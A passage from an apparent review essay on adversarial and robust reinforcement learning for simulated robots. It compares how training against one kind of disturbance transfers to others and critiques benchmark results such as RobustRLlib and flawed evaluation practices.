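That cell accounts for 77% of CoDRA's total cost over the grid, and it changes the ranking by worst-case cost. The policies trained with occasionally replaced actions had a cost of 1.65 there and nearly the same cost across the whole grid. They are probably a better choice than CoDRA for limiting the worst cost over these masses, even though the adversary they trained against acted only through the motor.

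Part of CoDRA's advantage on changed masses comes from having learned the task itself better. Without any disturbance, its cost was 0.08, compared with about 1.0 for mass randomization and about 2.4 for plain DDPG, so the baselines still balanced the ordinary pendulum poorly after 100,000 steps.

Lee and Lee suggest that CoDRA helps most where an unrestrained adversary would do the most damage, as on a task where a fall ends the episode. Their results on two tasks are consistent with this, but the tasks also differ in the number of links, the joint damping and the force limit. Running the double pendulum without early termination would test this more directly.

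### Random pushes in place of a learned adversary

To find out whether the adversary has to learn, Lee and Lee trained DDPG with random pushes on the same part of the pendulum. They drew each push from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3.

On the double pendulum, training with random pushes was the best baseline for forces up to 2 and in eight of the nine mass settings. It therefore beat mass randomization on most of the masses that the mass-randomized policies had trained with, even though it trained against a different disturbance. Random pushes may have helped mainly by showing the controller more situations during training, since the policies trained with them also beat plain DDPG when tested without any disturbance.

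Under a steady force of 2, training with CoDRA was clearly better than training with random pushes, with a cost of 0.62 compared with 2.54. Over the mass grid, the average costs were 0.89 and 1.28, a difference of only 1.3 standard errors. The experiment is good evidence that CoDRA's learned adversary improved resistance to pushes on this task, but it doesn't show that learning improved the transfer to different masses.

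On the single pendulum, the policy trained with random pushes had the highest cost of all in the worst mass cell, 39.23. It also did badly under the steady force, perhaps partly because independent pushes largely cancel out. At 25 control steps per second, pushes of this size average about 0.6 over one second, compared with 6 for the steady force. The steady force therefore had a very different time pattern from the pushes, even though it acted through the same channel.

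The random and learned pushes also differed in strength. About 40% of the random pushes on the single pendulum exceeded the learned adversary's limit of 2.5. On the double pendulum, where the limit was 5, only about 10% did. Isolating the effect of learning would require random and learned pushes with the same limit and average strength.

### Changes in dynamics that nobody specified in advance

Stanton and colleagues wanted protection against changes that the experimenter can't list beforehand. Their adversary shifts the next state. Since a change in mass, friction or motor strength always changes the next state too, these shifts can represent many physical errors, provided that each error's effect in a single step is small. The limit on each shift was $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007.

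The breadth of the channel may explain why training improved resistance to both friction and mass changes on three of the five robots. An adversary whose shift was a simple linear function of the state and action helped more consistently than one whose shift followed the gradient of the estimated return. Stanton and colleagues suspect that the gradient often points to states where the estimate is unreliable rather than states that are really bad for the robot.

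The researchers did not train the policies on changes in mass or friction, but they did use such changes to compare different limits on the adversary. They scored each limit by the area under the curve of return against mass or friction, using the same kinds of change as in their main results. The tests were therefore not fully held out, although using a single limit for all five robots left little room to tune it to each test.

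They also propose choosing the largest limit that doesn't noticeably reduce the return in the nominal environment, which requires no such tests. They say this would leave the HalfCheetah and Humanoid policies similar to ordinary ones, while the other three robots would still benefit. Testing with weaker motors or stiffer joints, for example, would show whether the rule works for shifts that nobody had looked at.

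Kim and Sreenath tested how far protection extends along parameters that training had already varied. Their method, RAPO, trains on a group of simulators with different physics and favours those in which the policy does badly. If $h_k$ is the estimated value of the states the policy reaches in simulator $k$, and $\rho_k$ is the original probability of choosing that simulator, the new probability is proportional to

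$$\rho_k\,e^{-\beta h_k}.$$

At $\beta=0$ this is ordinary domain randomization, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches training on only the worst simulator. A second component lowers the learning targets towards the values of the less favourable next states.

In tests of RAPO on Walker2d, mass, inertia, friction and motor torque were scaled one at a time by factors from 0.5 to 1.5, with 0.8 to 1.2 counted as the training range. Over five seeds, RAPO matched plain PPO inside that range and declined only modestly outside it. PPO collapsed outside the range, domain randomization delayed the decline, and RARL was unstable. RAPO, domain randomization and PPO ranked in that same order on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper.

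These are good results for extrapolation, but they aren't evidence of transfer between kinds of disturbance. Also, three of the six friction values outside the training range only repeated an easy condition, because friction above its normal value made no difference to the robots.

A harder test used a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, that weighed 0.28 kg and carried a load on a flexible cable. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 metres long. In the test, the load weighed 0.5 kg, the cable was one metre long, and random forces and torques were up to twice as large as in training.

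| Method | Crashes outside training range | Error outside (cm) | Error inside (cm) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| PPO with domain randomization | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

The errors cover only episodes without a crash, so they make the methods that crashed often look better than they were. RARL did better than PPO but crashed about twice as often as domain randomization. The test changed the load, the cable and the random forces together, so it can't show which of these changes RARL had helped with.

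RAPO's record of no crashes is also less certain than it looks. Kim and Sreenath give 20 episodes as the basis for the crash rates, and a policy that crashes 14% of the time would still get through 20 episodes without a crash about once in 20 attempts. (Rates of 12% and 16% can't come from 20 episodes alone, so the published rates may combine several sets.)

### Body shapes missing from the training data

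Changed body shapes are a more demanding case. Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, studied policies trained only on recorded data. Their method, DROCO, combines a small set of recordings from the normal robot with a large set from an altered one. For the altered robot's data, several models predict what the normal robot would have done next, and the method favours the prediction with the lowest estimated value, without using an adversary to push the robot.

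In the main robustness experiment, the altered HalfCheetah's back thigh joint could turn through only 1% of its usual range. DROCO's policy scored 67.4 on the normal robot, on a scale where an expert policy scores 100. With mild new limits on joint movement, the score fell by 19.3%, to 54.4. With mild changes to the size of body parts, which were absent from the data, it fell by 42.1%, to about 39.

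Qiao and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the absence of altered body shapes from the training data. That is plausible, but two mild changes of different kinds may not be equally difficult. Checking this explanation would require a HalfCheetah policy trained on recordings of altered body shapes and tested on both kinds of change. If it did better than the first policy on body shapes and worse on joint limits, the training data would explain the difference. The study does test the robustness of policies trained on altered body shapes, but only for Hopper and Ant, so it doesn't compare the two kinds of training on the same robot.

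DROCO held up better than OTDF, an earlier method that selects recordings by their similarity to the normal robot's. OTDF started higher than DROCO, at 79.6, but its score fell by 62.4%, to about 30, with the changed body shapes. So DROCO offered some protection against a change it had no data on, though its loss was still severe.

The amount of data can matter as much as its kind. Qiao and colleagues trained another earlier method, IGDF, on Hopper using recordings of the robot with limited joints, plus either 10% or all of the normal robot's recordings. When they tested it with mild changes in body shape, its score fell by 66.9% with 10% of the normal recordings and by 21.8% with all of them. A large drop on a new kind of disturbance may therefore reflect too little data from the normal robot.

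### Small image perturbations and ordinary image changes

The clearest reported case of training that backfired is older and comes from video games. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested policies that play Atari games from screen images. Some had ordinary training, and others were trained with SA-DDQN or RADIAL, two methods that protect a policy against small, deliberately chosen changes to individual pixels.

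The test changes needed no knowledge of the policy. Korkmaz altered brightness and contrast, blurred the image, added compression artefacts, changed the perspective, and rotated or shifted the picture slightly. When Korkmaz varied the strength of these changes, the specially trained policies failed across a wide range of settings that ordinary policies could handle. For example, brightness shifts between 3.1 and 20 removed nearly all of the specially trained policy's score but hardly affected the ordinary one's.

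Korkmaz explains this by the scale of the patterns in the image. The deliberate attacks mostly add fine detail, whereas a brightness change affects broad areas, so training against the attacks doesn't protect against brightness changes. It's less clear why the training should make a policy more sensitive to brightness than before, and the experiments don't isolate a cause.

The finding doesn't hold for every change. When each change was tested at one fixed strength in the games BankHeist and Pong, almost all policies lost nearly all of their score, so that comparison can't rank them. The exception was blurred images in BankHeist, where the robustly trained SA-DDQN lost 0.3% of its score and the ordinary policy lost 98%. Blur removes fine detail, so a policy that relies less on that detail could well be less affected.

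The policies in this evidence choose from a short list of game actions, and every disturbance, in training and in testing, was a change to the image. We therefore can't use this evidence to predict whether a walking robot trained against pushes will cope with a slippery floor. It does show that training against some image changes can fail to protect against others.

### Which pairings have evidence

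The table below covers only pairings in which the test changed the kind of disturbance, so it leaves out RAPO's extended parameter ranges.

| Training | Test | Evidence for transfer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small errors in the next state | Mass and friction | Seen on three of five robots (Stanton and colleagues) |
| CoDRA's learned pushes | Link masses | Seen on the double pendulum, no clear gain on the single one; too few tasks (Lee and Lee) |
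| Random pushes | Link masses | Good result on one pendulum and bad on the other; too few tasks (Lee and Lee) |
| Randomized masses | Steady push | Failed on the single pendulum; too few tasks (Lee and Lee) |
| Recordings of limited joints | Body shape | Partial protection on HalfCheetah; the cause of the larger loss is unclear (Qiao and colleagues) |
| Small pixel changes | Brightness | Failed in Atari games (Korkmaz) |

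The first row has the best support among the simulated robots, and its training disturbance can imitate the test changes directly. The pendulum results are less consistent than simple physics would suggest, given that pushes and masses both act as forces on the pole. Physical similarity makes transfer plausible, but the learning algorithm still has to find a policy that uses that similarity.

None of the five studies trained policies against pushes and then introduced delayed commands or faulty sensors only at test time. Both tests matter because, in the simple balancing model, better resistance to pushes makes a policy less tolerant of delays and sensor faults. An experimenter could run both on existing push-trained policies without retraining them.

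## What do benchmarks covering many disturbances find?

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers who invented a method also chose the tests and the methods to compare it with. The builders of a shared benchmark instead fix the tasks and disturbances, collect methods from many groups, train them, freeze the policies and run every policy through the same conditions. This prevents a method's inventors from choosing the range of masses on which it looks best.

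Laixi Shi is an author of both benchmarks described below and of two methods that appear in them, RSC and SPiDR. This overlap can affect which tasks a benchmark includes, though it doesn't make the scores wrong.

RRLS, the suite by Zouitine and colleagues, mostly varies physical parameters. A broader benchmark is useful because the best method can change with the disturbance. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, list five things that can change: the starting state, the observations, the way hardware executes the policy, the dynamics and the reward. In published benchmark results and in their own small grid-world experiments, the ranking of methods depended on which of these changed, and no method was best throughout. (Their grid-world policies kept learning after the change, so that part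 is evidence about adaptation more than about frozen policies.)

### Robust-Gymnasium

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, offer more than sixty tasks in eleven sets. These include the usual MuJoCo robots, robot arms, dexterous hands, a humanoid, tasks with safety limits and tasks for several cooperating agents. The user picks a task and adds one or more "disruptors":

- **Observation:** the policy receives a false state, or the learning algorithm receives a false reward.
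- **Action:** the robot executes something other than the command the policy chose.
- **Environment:** the robot's body, gravity, wind or workspace changes. In one task, a second robot arm gets in the way.

Disturbances can be random or adversarial, and the environment can also change in a fixed or gradual way. The user decides whether a disturbance acts at every step, once per episode or at intervals. Not every task supports every type of disturbance. For example, the task lists for the dexterous hands include false states, actions and rewards but no changes in dynamics.

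The featured adversary is a large language model. The program sends it the current state and reward and prompts it for a slightly altered state, which the policy receives instead. On Ant, this lowered PPO's return more than uniform random noise did, and attacks every 100 steps did more harm than attacks every 500. But nobody trained the language model against the policy, so this is a much weaker test than training a new adversary against the frozen policy.

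Gu and colleagues distinguish post-training tests, in which the disturbance appears only after the policy has stopped learning, from in-training tests, in which it is also present during learning. They ran both with ordinary PPO on HalfCheetah, adding random noise to the observations or actions. Performance fell faster when the policy had been trained without the noise.

They tested all four robust baselines only with the in-training version, on the following tasks.

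| Method | What it targets | Disturbance in the test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OMPO | Changing dynamics | Gravity and wind on Ant, body shape on Hopper | Much worse than without the disturbance |
| RSC | Misleading correlations | Linked changes to a door's distance and handle height, or to an object's position and colour | Steady return throughout training |
| ATLA | False observations | The same as for RSC | Less robust than RSC |
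| DBC | Irrelevant detail in images | The same as for RSC | Less robust than RSC |

This table gives mixed evidence on whether methods do best on the disturbance they target. RSC beat two methods designed for something else, but OMPO did badly on its own target. In OMPO's Ant test, gravity varied between 9.81 and 19.62, so the robot weighed 50% more than usual on average, and part of the drop may come from the extra weight rather than the variation. DBC was designed for camera images but learned from numerical state readings here.

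Gu and colleagues present these results as learning curves over three seeds, without a table of final returns. They didn't run PPO or SAC on the same door and lifting tasks, so it's unclear whether ATLA and DBC were any better than ordinary training. They also didn't test RARL. I would treat this benchmark mainly as a useful tool. Its experiments provide little evidence about how a finished policy copes with a new disturbance, because the robust policies had trained under the test disturbance.

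*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, describes RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium as young libraries with limited adoption so far.

### How RobustRLlib specifies a disturbance

RobustRLlib, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026, is much closer to the test that adversarial training needs. It contains 17 robust methods and six standard ones, and most of its experiments apply disturbances only to frozen policies.

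Seven settings define each disturbance: the source (where it enters), the factor (what changes), the mode (how the program constructs it), the magnitude, the resampling rule (how often the program draws a new value), an optional schedule, and a seed that makes random draws repeatable. Three of the disturbances for Hopper look like this:

| Source | Factor | Mode | Magnitude | Resampling and schedule |
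| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamics | Gravity | Parametric | 1.3 times normal | Fixed |
| Observation | Sensor readings | Stochastic | Standard deviation of 0.10 | New noise at every step |
| Dynamics | Motor strength | Non-stationary | Down to 0.8 times normal | Steady decline over 1,000 steps |

"Hopper with weaker motors" could mean motors that are weak from the start, motors that fade during the episode, or motors whose strength goes up and down. RobustRLlib tests all three. Its disturbances can come from the dynamics, observations, actions, rewards or safety costs, delays, or the meaning of the scene, such as a goal that has moved.

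The main experiment has 220 settings, half for methods that learn by practising in the simulator (online) and half for methods that learn only from recordings (offline). It changes one factor at a time, at four levels of severity. On Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the factors are gravity, body shape and motor strength, and the multipliers are the same for all three:

| Level | Multipliers |
| --- | --- |
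| Q1 | 0.9 and 1.1 |
| Q2 | 0.8 and 1.2 |
| Q3 | 0.7 and 1.3 |
| Q4 | 0.6 and 1.4 |

The other tasks include a robot arm that reaches for a target, a ball in a maze and a racing car. Chen and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and ran each policy for 20 episodes in every setting. They reused the evaluation seed, so differences between methods depend less on lucky starting positions.

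### The lead of robust methods over standard ones

The benchmark converts each return to a score, where 0 is roughly what a random policy gets and 100 is what an expert or another fixed reference gets. The robust methods led the standard ones by 10.3 points on average at Q1 and by 5.1 at Q4. Both groups scored lower as the disturbances grew.

So the robust methods were ahead at every level, but they lost 5.2 points more than the standard methods between Q1 and Q4. This doesn't necessarily mean they are fragile, because the gap tends to shrink when all scores fall towards those of a random policy. For example, if the standard methods had fallen from 60 to 30 (invented numbers), the robust methods would have led by about 17% at both levels. The comparison also doesn't subtract any lead the robust methods had without disturbances.

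The choice of comparison is a bigger problem. Each robust method builds on a standard algorithm, its base learner, and some base learners are better than others. Chen and colleagues therefore report two gains for each family of methods, one over the average of all six standard methods and one over the method's own base learner, where the benchmark includes it.

| Family | Lead over all standard methods | Lead over own base learner (95% interval) | Methods in the second comparison |
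| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online, changed learning rule (such as ATLA) | 9.5 | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 3 |
| Online, disturbed training environment (RARL, domain randomization) | 9.6 | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 2 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 1 |
| Offline, changed data | 7.6 | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 1 |
| Offline, learned model of the dynamics | 9.8 | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 3 |

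The first comparison can be misleading, as the last row shows. All three methods in that family build on IQL, a standard algorithm for learning from recordings. Most of their 9.8-point lead comes from IQL itself, and the remaining 2.5 points could be due to chance.

Weighted by the number of methods in each family, the average lead is about 7.9 points over all standard methods and about 4.1 over the base learners. The second average covers only ten of the 14 methods, but it suggests that roughly half of the overall lead is unrelated to robust training.

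The first comparison has another flaw for the online families. Four of the six standard methods are offline, and the online and offline halves share only the three walking and hopping robots. An online method's lead therefore also reflects the advantage of live practice and any differences in difficulty between the remaining tasks.

Training budgets also differ. SAC and the methods built on it trained for 1 million steps, PPO and RARL for 2 million, and ATLA and its variant ATLA-SA for about 5 million. Chen and colleagues reasonably argue that PPO needs more steps than SAC to learn the same amount, and they note that its 2 million steps on Walker2d still took half as long to compute. For ATLA they kept the budgets from the original study, which also gave ordinary PPO less training. That makes the results comparable with older ones, but it repeats the older study's unequal comparison. Two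 of the three methods behind the 5.5-point gain in the first row had about two and a half times as many training steps as their base learner. Training PPO for 5 million steps would show how much of the gain comes from the extra training.

### RARL and its base learners

The library contains two versions of RARL, one that learns with PPO and one with TRPO. On the walking and hopping robots, the adversary could push with up to 5 newtons, and it and the protagonist trained in alternating blocks of equal length. The maze and the racing car needed a gentler version, in which the adversary started late, sometimes applied no force, and got fewer updates than the protagonist.

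Gravity, body shape and motor strength are all a change of channel for RARL, so its scores here are a direct test of whether training against pushes protects a policy against wrong physics. Unfortunately, the paper shows them only as bars in charts. The closest printed number is the 6.6-point gain in the table above, which averages two methods. These must be RARL with PPO and domain randomization with SAC (DR-SAC), because the benchmark has no scores for plain TRPO. If $g$ stands for the gain over the base learner,

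$$g_{\text{RARL-PPO}} = 13.2 - g_{\text{DR-SAC}}.$$

An average gain of 6.6 points could mean that domain randomization and RARL each gained 6.6, or that domain randomization gained 13 and RARL almost nothing. The interval of 3.8 to 9.6 is for the average, so it can't show which is right. DR-SAC had the best scores under changed dynamics, but that doesn't show it either, because SAC-based methods generally scored higher than PPO-based ones on the walking and hopping robots.

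The benchmark also lacks scores for plain TRPO. It already includes RARL with TRPO, so adding this one baseline could have tested Pinto and colleagues' 2017 claim that RARL beats TRPO even without disturbances.

In RRLS, by contrast, RARL's average was below that of its base learner, TD3, on three of the five robots. The two benchmarks don't necessarily contradict each other, because RRLS covers much wider ranges of mass and friction, and its version of RARL may work poorly with TD3. Still, RobustRLlib's printed numbers don't show whether a single adversary helps against changed physics.

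### Stated targets and measured strengths

A second experiment tests which kinds of disturbance each method withstands. Both online and offline methods are tested on Hopper under the same 22 settings. These settings cover noisy or falsified observations, altered actions, changed dynamics, delays and, in two cases, rewards corrupted during training. A separate door-opening task tests how well the online methods alone handle misleading cues.

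DR-SAC did best when the dynamics changed or commands were executed late. ATLA-SA-PPO did best when observations or actions were disturbed. Among the offline methods, the best one depended on the source of the disturbance. Chen and colleagues conclude that the disturbance a method was designed for doesn't determine where it performs best.

That is true but incomplete. Both online leaders did win against the disturbances they target, which are changes in dynamics for domain randomization and in observations for ATLA-SA. More surprisingly, each also won against a disturbance it had never trained for. DR-SAC trained with randomized gravity, body shape and motor strength but no delays, and still gave the best protection against late commands. In the simple balancing model from the previous section, strong corrections made delay more harmful. A policy trained with varying motor strength may have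 learned milder corrections that tolerate delay better, though nobody has tested this explanation.

RARL also targets dynamics, but it wasn't the best method there. Even the dynamics setting that looks closest to RARL's training is very different from it. This setting pushes the torso with 60 newtons for 12 steps of 8 milliseconds each, once every 250 steps. The force is twelve times the one used in RARL's training, and it acts on a different point of the body. RARL's adversary would have to push in one direction for more than a second to transfer as much momentum.

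The experiment also tests push-trained policies under delays or sensor noise that were absent from their training, which the transfer studies did not do. The paper again plots RARL's scores without giving the numbers.

Apart from the door task, all of these results come from one robot, Hopper, which falls easily. A disturbance that makes Hopper fall may only slow HalfCheetah down, so the methods could well rank differently on a robot with more legs.

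### Several disturbances at once

Because real robots usually have more than one thing wrong with them, Chen and colleagues took lists of disturbances from two earlier robotics projects and applied all the disturbances in each list together. The list for Hopper includes changes in friction, link masses and motor strength, along with 119-newton pushes on the torso, noisy motor torques and commands that arrive 8 to 16 milliseconds late. The list for Pusher, a robot arm that moves an object to a goal, includes changes in mass, damping and motor strength, along with sensor noise, an irregular control rate and a goal 25 centimetres from its usual place.

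The strongest online method, ATLA-SA-PPO, and the strongest offline method, RORL, both fell below half of their scores without disturbances. RORL trains a policy to act consistently when its observations change slightly. Combining the disturbances lowered scores more than any single disturbance did.

On Hopper, though, the delay alone took away about two-thirds of the score, and the changes in dynamics took away even more, so any combination that included either was bound to fall below half. The result shows how vulnerable these policies are, but it isn't evidence that the disturbances make each other worse. Testing that requires comparing the combined loss with what the separate losses predict. If delay leaves a third of the score and another change leaves 60%, the two together would leave 20% if their proportional losses were independent. Only a score below 20% would suggest that they make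 each other worse.

The finding that dynamics does the most damage needs similar care. On Hopper, the "dynamics" disturbance combines four changes, while "latency" is a single change. On Pusher, some of the ranges are enormous, with link masses from 0.03 to 32 times normal. The earlier project trained its policies on those ranges, whereas Chen and colleagues test policies that were not trained on them. These choices made it likely that dynamics would do the most damage.

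### Averages over mostly indifferent disturbances

Every score above is an average over settings, tasks and seeds, with no worst-case score reported, and most of the disturbances aren't designed to exploit a policy's weaknesses. Of the 220 settings in the main experiment, eight are adversarial. All eight are in the maze tasks and follow fixed rules, such as turning the ball's motion by 70 degrees or cancelling part of its movement towards the goal. In the Hopper experiment, four of the 22 settings are adversarial. Two push back against the chosen action, and two alter the observation at each step to change the policy's action at that step as much as possible. Single-step attacks like these last two did much less damage than a learned attack in the observation experiments of Sun and colleagues.

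Nobody trained a new adversary against any of the frozen policies, not even those that are supposed to resist adversaries.

The attack on observations requires a policy without memory, according to the paper, but the winner, ATLA-SA-PPO, has a memory covering the last 100 steps. The paper doesn't describe how the researchers attacked it. If they used a weaker attack instead, its lead on observations is partly an artefact.

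DR-SAC had a different advantage, because it trained with multipliers between 0.9 and 1.1 on the same three factors that the main experiment varies for the walking and hopping robots. Q1 lies exactly at the edge of that range, so DR-SAC's Q1 score is close to a training score. Its Q2 to Q4 scores measure how far its robustness extends when those same factors vary.

### Severity in the simulator and on real hardware

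The levels Q1 to Q4 rank settings by their distance from normal, which doesn't always match their difficulty. On the reaching arm, motors with a tenth of their usual strength are at Q3 and motors with twice their usual strength are at Q4, because 2 is slightly further from 1 than 0.1 is. Most engineers would expect the weak motors to be harder. Settings equally far from normal can also get different levels. For the racing car, a friction multiplier of 1.2 is at Q2 and one of 0.8 is at Q3. An average over all tasks at Q4 therefore mixes some very hard settings with some that may be easy.

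It's also unclear which level a real robot would correspond to. The experiments had no physical Hopper to compare the levels with, but Chen and colleagues did have measurements from a real robot for one other task. They fine-tuned a large model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, and had it use two arms to insert a battery into a computer mouse. On the real robot, the delay was 83 milliseconds and the error in the joint commands was 0.02 radians. Both correspond to Q2, so for these two factors the mildest test was easier than normal operation.

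The same task shows how poorly the size of a change predicts its effect. The strongest blur altered the image by only 13% but left the policy with a third of its nominal performance. A change in brightness altered the image about seven times as much and cost almost nothing. (Performance here means how closely the arms followed a recorded demonstration, which isn't quite the same as getting the battery in.)

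### High scores without safe operation

The last experiments use Isaac Lab, a simulator that runs thousands of robots in parallel. One task is walking with the Unitree G1, a humanoid. In the other, a Franka robot arm opens a drawer. Chen and colleagues measured performance and safety separately:

| Robot | Performance | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G1 | Return under five disturbances beyond the training ranges | Share of episodes in which the robot stays up for 20 seconds with commands delayed by 20 to 80 milliseconds |
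| Franka arm | Share of episodes in which the drawer opens more than 30 centimetres | Share of episodes in which the strain on the joint limits stays within a budget |

They compared ordinary PPO, PPO with domain randomization (DR-PPO) and ATLA-PPO with two methods that also train the policy to stay within a safety limit, RAMU-PPO and SPiDR-PPO. SPiDR trains across randomized simulators and adds a penalty where the simulators' predictions disagree, so the policy keeps a larger safety margin when the outcome is uncertain. They ran each method with three seeds and 128 episodes per condition.

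On the drawer task, DR-PPO and SPiDR-PPO both succeeded in 99.6% of episodes. SPiDR-PPO stayed within the arm's joint-limit budget in 84% of episodes, while DR-PPO never did. Judged by success rate alone, the two policies would have seemed equally robust.

DR-PPO's training didn't include the safety cost, so it couldn't learn to stay within the budget. Its result therefore shows a problem with scoring policies by return, which doesn't measure damage that the reward leaves out, more than a problem with domain randomization. Measuring what SPiDR's robust training adds would also require a policy trained with the safety cost but without randomization or the penalty for disagreement. SPiDR-PPO still exceeded the budget in about one episode in six.

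On the humanoid, the two policies with the highest return stayed upright in only about a quarter of the episodes with delayed commands. This failure is more serious than the one on the drawer, because staying upright is part of the task. However, performance and safety were measured under different disturbances, which partly explains the gap between them.

The paper is also unclear about some results and training conditions. One passage implies that the highest-scoring policies did badly under delay, while another describes SPiDR-PPO as leading in both return and survival. Both can be true only if the passages measure return under different conditions. The paper gives two lists of the conditions DR-PPO was trained under for walking, and only one mentions delays, of 20 to 60 milliseconds. Depending on which list is right, DR-PPO's training covered either most of the delays in the safety test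 or none of them.

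## Why did narrow evaluations overstate the gains?

Individual studies have shown several causes of the overstated gains. Researchers often tested policies close to their training conditions, where even a policy specialized for those conditions does well. Schott and colleagues found that policies trained at one attack strength resisted mainly that strength. Which of two policies scores higher can depend on the range of disturbances tested. An average score can hide very poor performance in one setting, and a policy that withstands a badly trained adversary may fail completely against a better-trained one. Even when the range is sensible and the adversary is strong, researchers can inflate results by choosing settings on the test they later report, comparing their method with weak baselines, or mistaking lucky training runs for improvements.

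### Choosing settings on the reported test

Someone developing a new method trains it many times, with different learning rates, force limits and network sizes, and keeps the version that scores best. If that score comes from the same grid of masses and friction values that later appears in the paper, the grid has become part of the training data, even though no episode on it updated the policy's weights.

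Some of the resulting error comes from luck. Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good settings, and returns vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 800. With five seeds per setting, each average has a standard error of $800/\sqrt5\approx 358$. The highest of the 20 averages is typically 1.87 standard errors too high, or about 670 points. If the researcher tried only the default settings for the baseline, the new method appears to lead by about 670 points even though it's no better. Training the chosen setting again with new seeds removes this error.

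Testing with new seeds doesn't help if the chosen setting suits that grid and little else. A force limit that works well for torso masses between 0.7 and 1.3 times normal may work badly at 2.0, and retesting on the same grid can't show that.

Choosing among checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved at different points in training, raises the same problem. Returns go up and down during adversarial training, so the highest point of a learning curve is partly luck. A researcher who picks the checkpoint at that point and reports its score from the curve is again reporting the best of many noisy measurements.

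Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, provide a recent example involving attacks on observations. They compared eight training methods on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, using an unusually thorough attack with 2,328 attackers for each method on each robot. But they also used this evaluation to choose which policy to report. They shortlisted policies by their return without an attack, discarded those that did badly against 40 attackers, ran the full evaluation on the rest and reported the one that did best.

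Each attack ran for 1,000 episodes, so the published score is probably accurate for that one policy. It is less informative about the method, because the policy was the best of several candidates, and someone who trains only one can't expect to do as well.

The paper's results allow a rough check of how much the selection mattered. Two of the new methods, RaC-SA and RaC-Radial, have a setting for how much return the policy may lose under attack. Andam and colleagues set this tolerance to 10%, 20% or 50%. In all six combinations of method and robot, the main result for one family of attacks equals the best of the three tolerance results. The best tolerance was 50% once, 20% three times and 10% twice.

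With the tolerance fixed at 20%, RaC-SA's score under these attacks would drop from 4802 to 4435 on HalfCheetah and from 4858 to 4564 on Walker2d. SA, the older method it extends, scored 3796 and 803. So picking the tolerance separately for each robot accounts for about a third of the lead on HalfCheetah and very little of the lead on Walker2d. (This check is slightly harsh on RaC-SA, since the researchers also picked SA's policies from a search over settings.)

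### Why the training adversary is a bad judge

A researcher could avoid using the test by choosing the settings with the highest return in training. But a high return may only mean that the adversary is weak, as in these invented results:

| How the adversary learns | Return against it | Return on a mass and friction grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardly at all | 3300 | 1900 |
| Steadily | 2600 | 2700 |
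| So fast that the robot never learns to hop | 400 | 500 |

The robot with the highest training return faced almost no disturbances, but choosing the one with the lowest return instead would select a robot that can't hop.

Better training algorithms wouldn't solve this if the force limit is one of the settings. Let $\mathcal N_\varepsilon$ be the set of adversaries with force limit $\varepsilon$, and let

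$$V(\varepsilon)=\max_\pi\min_{\nu\in\mathcal N_\varepsilon}J(\pi,\nu)$$

be the return of a perfectly trained protagonist against a perfectly trained adversary. Raising the limit gives the adversary more options and takes none away, so $V$ can only fall or stay level. It is highest at $\varepsilon=0$, where the adversary can do nothing. A search for the highest training return would therefore recommend switching the adversary off.

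A separate validation set, like the one Vinitsky and colleagues used, avoids the problem because every candidate faces the same conditions, however strong its own adversary was. The researcher then retrains the policy with the chosen setting and new seeds, and runs the final test once.

Separating validation from the final test doesn't reveal a policy's weakness to disturbances that neither includes. In the simple balancing model, for example, stronger corrections resist pushes better but tolerate less delay. Validation with steady pushes would select the stronger corrections, and a final test with different steady pushes would confirm the choice without revealing the lost tolerance for delay. The result would support a claim about new steady pushes, but a claim about unfamiliar kinds of disturbance needs a final test with a kind that appeared in neither training nor validation.

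*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compares methods for training image classifiers that should work on new types of image. The methods did better when their settings were chosen using spare images of the types used in training than when they were chosen by performance on a type left out of training. If the same holds for robots, an unfamiliar kind of disturbance is more useful in the final test than for choosing a policy's settings.

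### What each baseline isolates

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a baseline as an experimental control. A policy trained without disturbances, like the 2017 TRPO baseline, differs from an adversarially trained one in several ways at once, so better controls remove these differences one at a time.

| Baseline | What a lead over it shows |
| --- | --- |
| Undisturbed training, default settings | The combined effect of disturbances, learned timing, extra tuning and extra simulation |
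| Undisturbed training, same learner, equal tuning and equal simulation | The effect of training with disturbances |
| Random forces of equal size at the same points | The effect of an adversary that learns |
| Domain randomization | Whether pushes protect better than varying the physics directly |

Random forces can have the same limit as a learned adversary's and still be weaker on average. An adversary with a limit of 3 can push at full strength all the time, whereas forces drawn uniformly between −3 and 3 have an average strength of 1.5. A closer match would switch at random between −3 and 3 and hold each push for about as long as the adversary does. The random forces in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* varied at 5 hertz and didn't fully protect the four-legged robot from a learned adversary.

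Equal simulation also has two reasonable meanings. Suppose a protagonist and its adversary each learn from a million time steps. The baseline could get one million steps, to match the protagonist's training, or two million, to match the total simulation. If the protagonist's lead disappears when the baseline gets two million, the user could have done as well by training for longer without an adversary.

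Equal tuning means both methods get the same number of attempts. The textbook suggests publishing this budget. In its example, all algorithms get a shared budget of 30 validation runs before the final runs, which use fixed settings on five held-out seeds.

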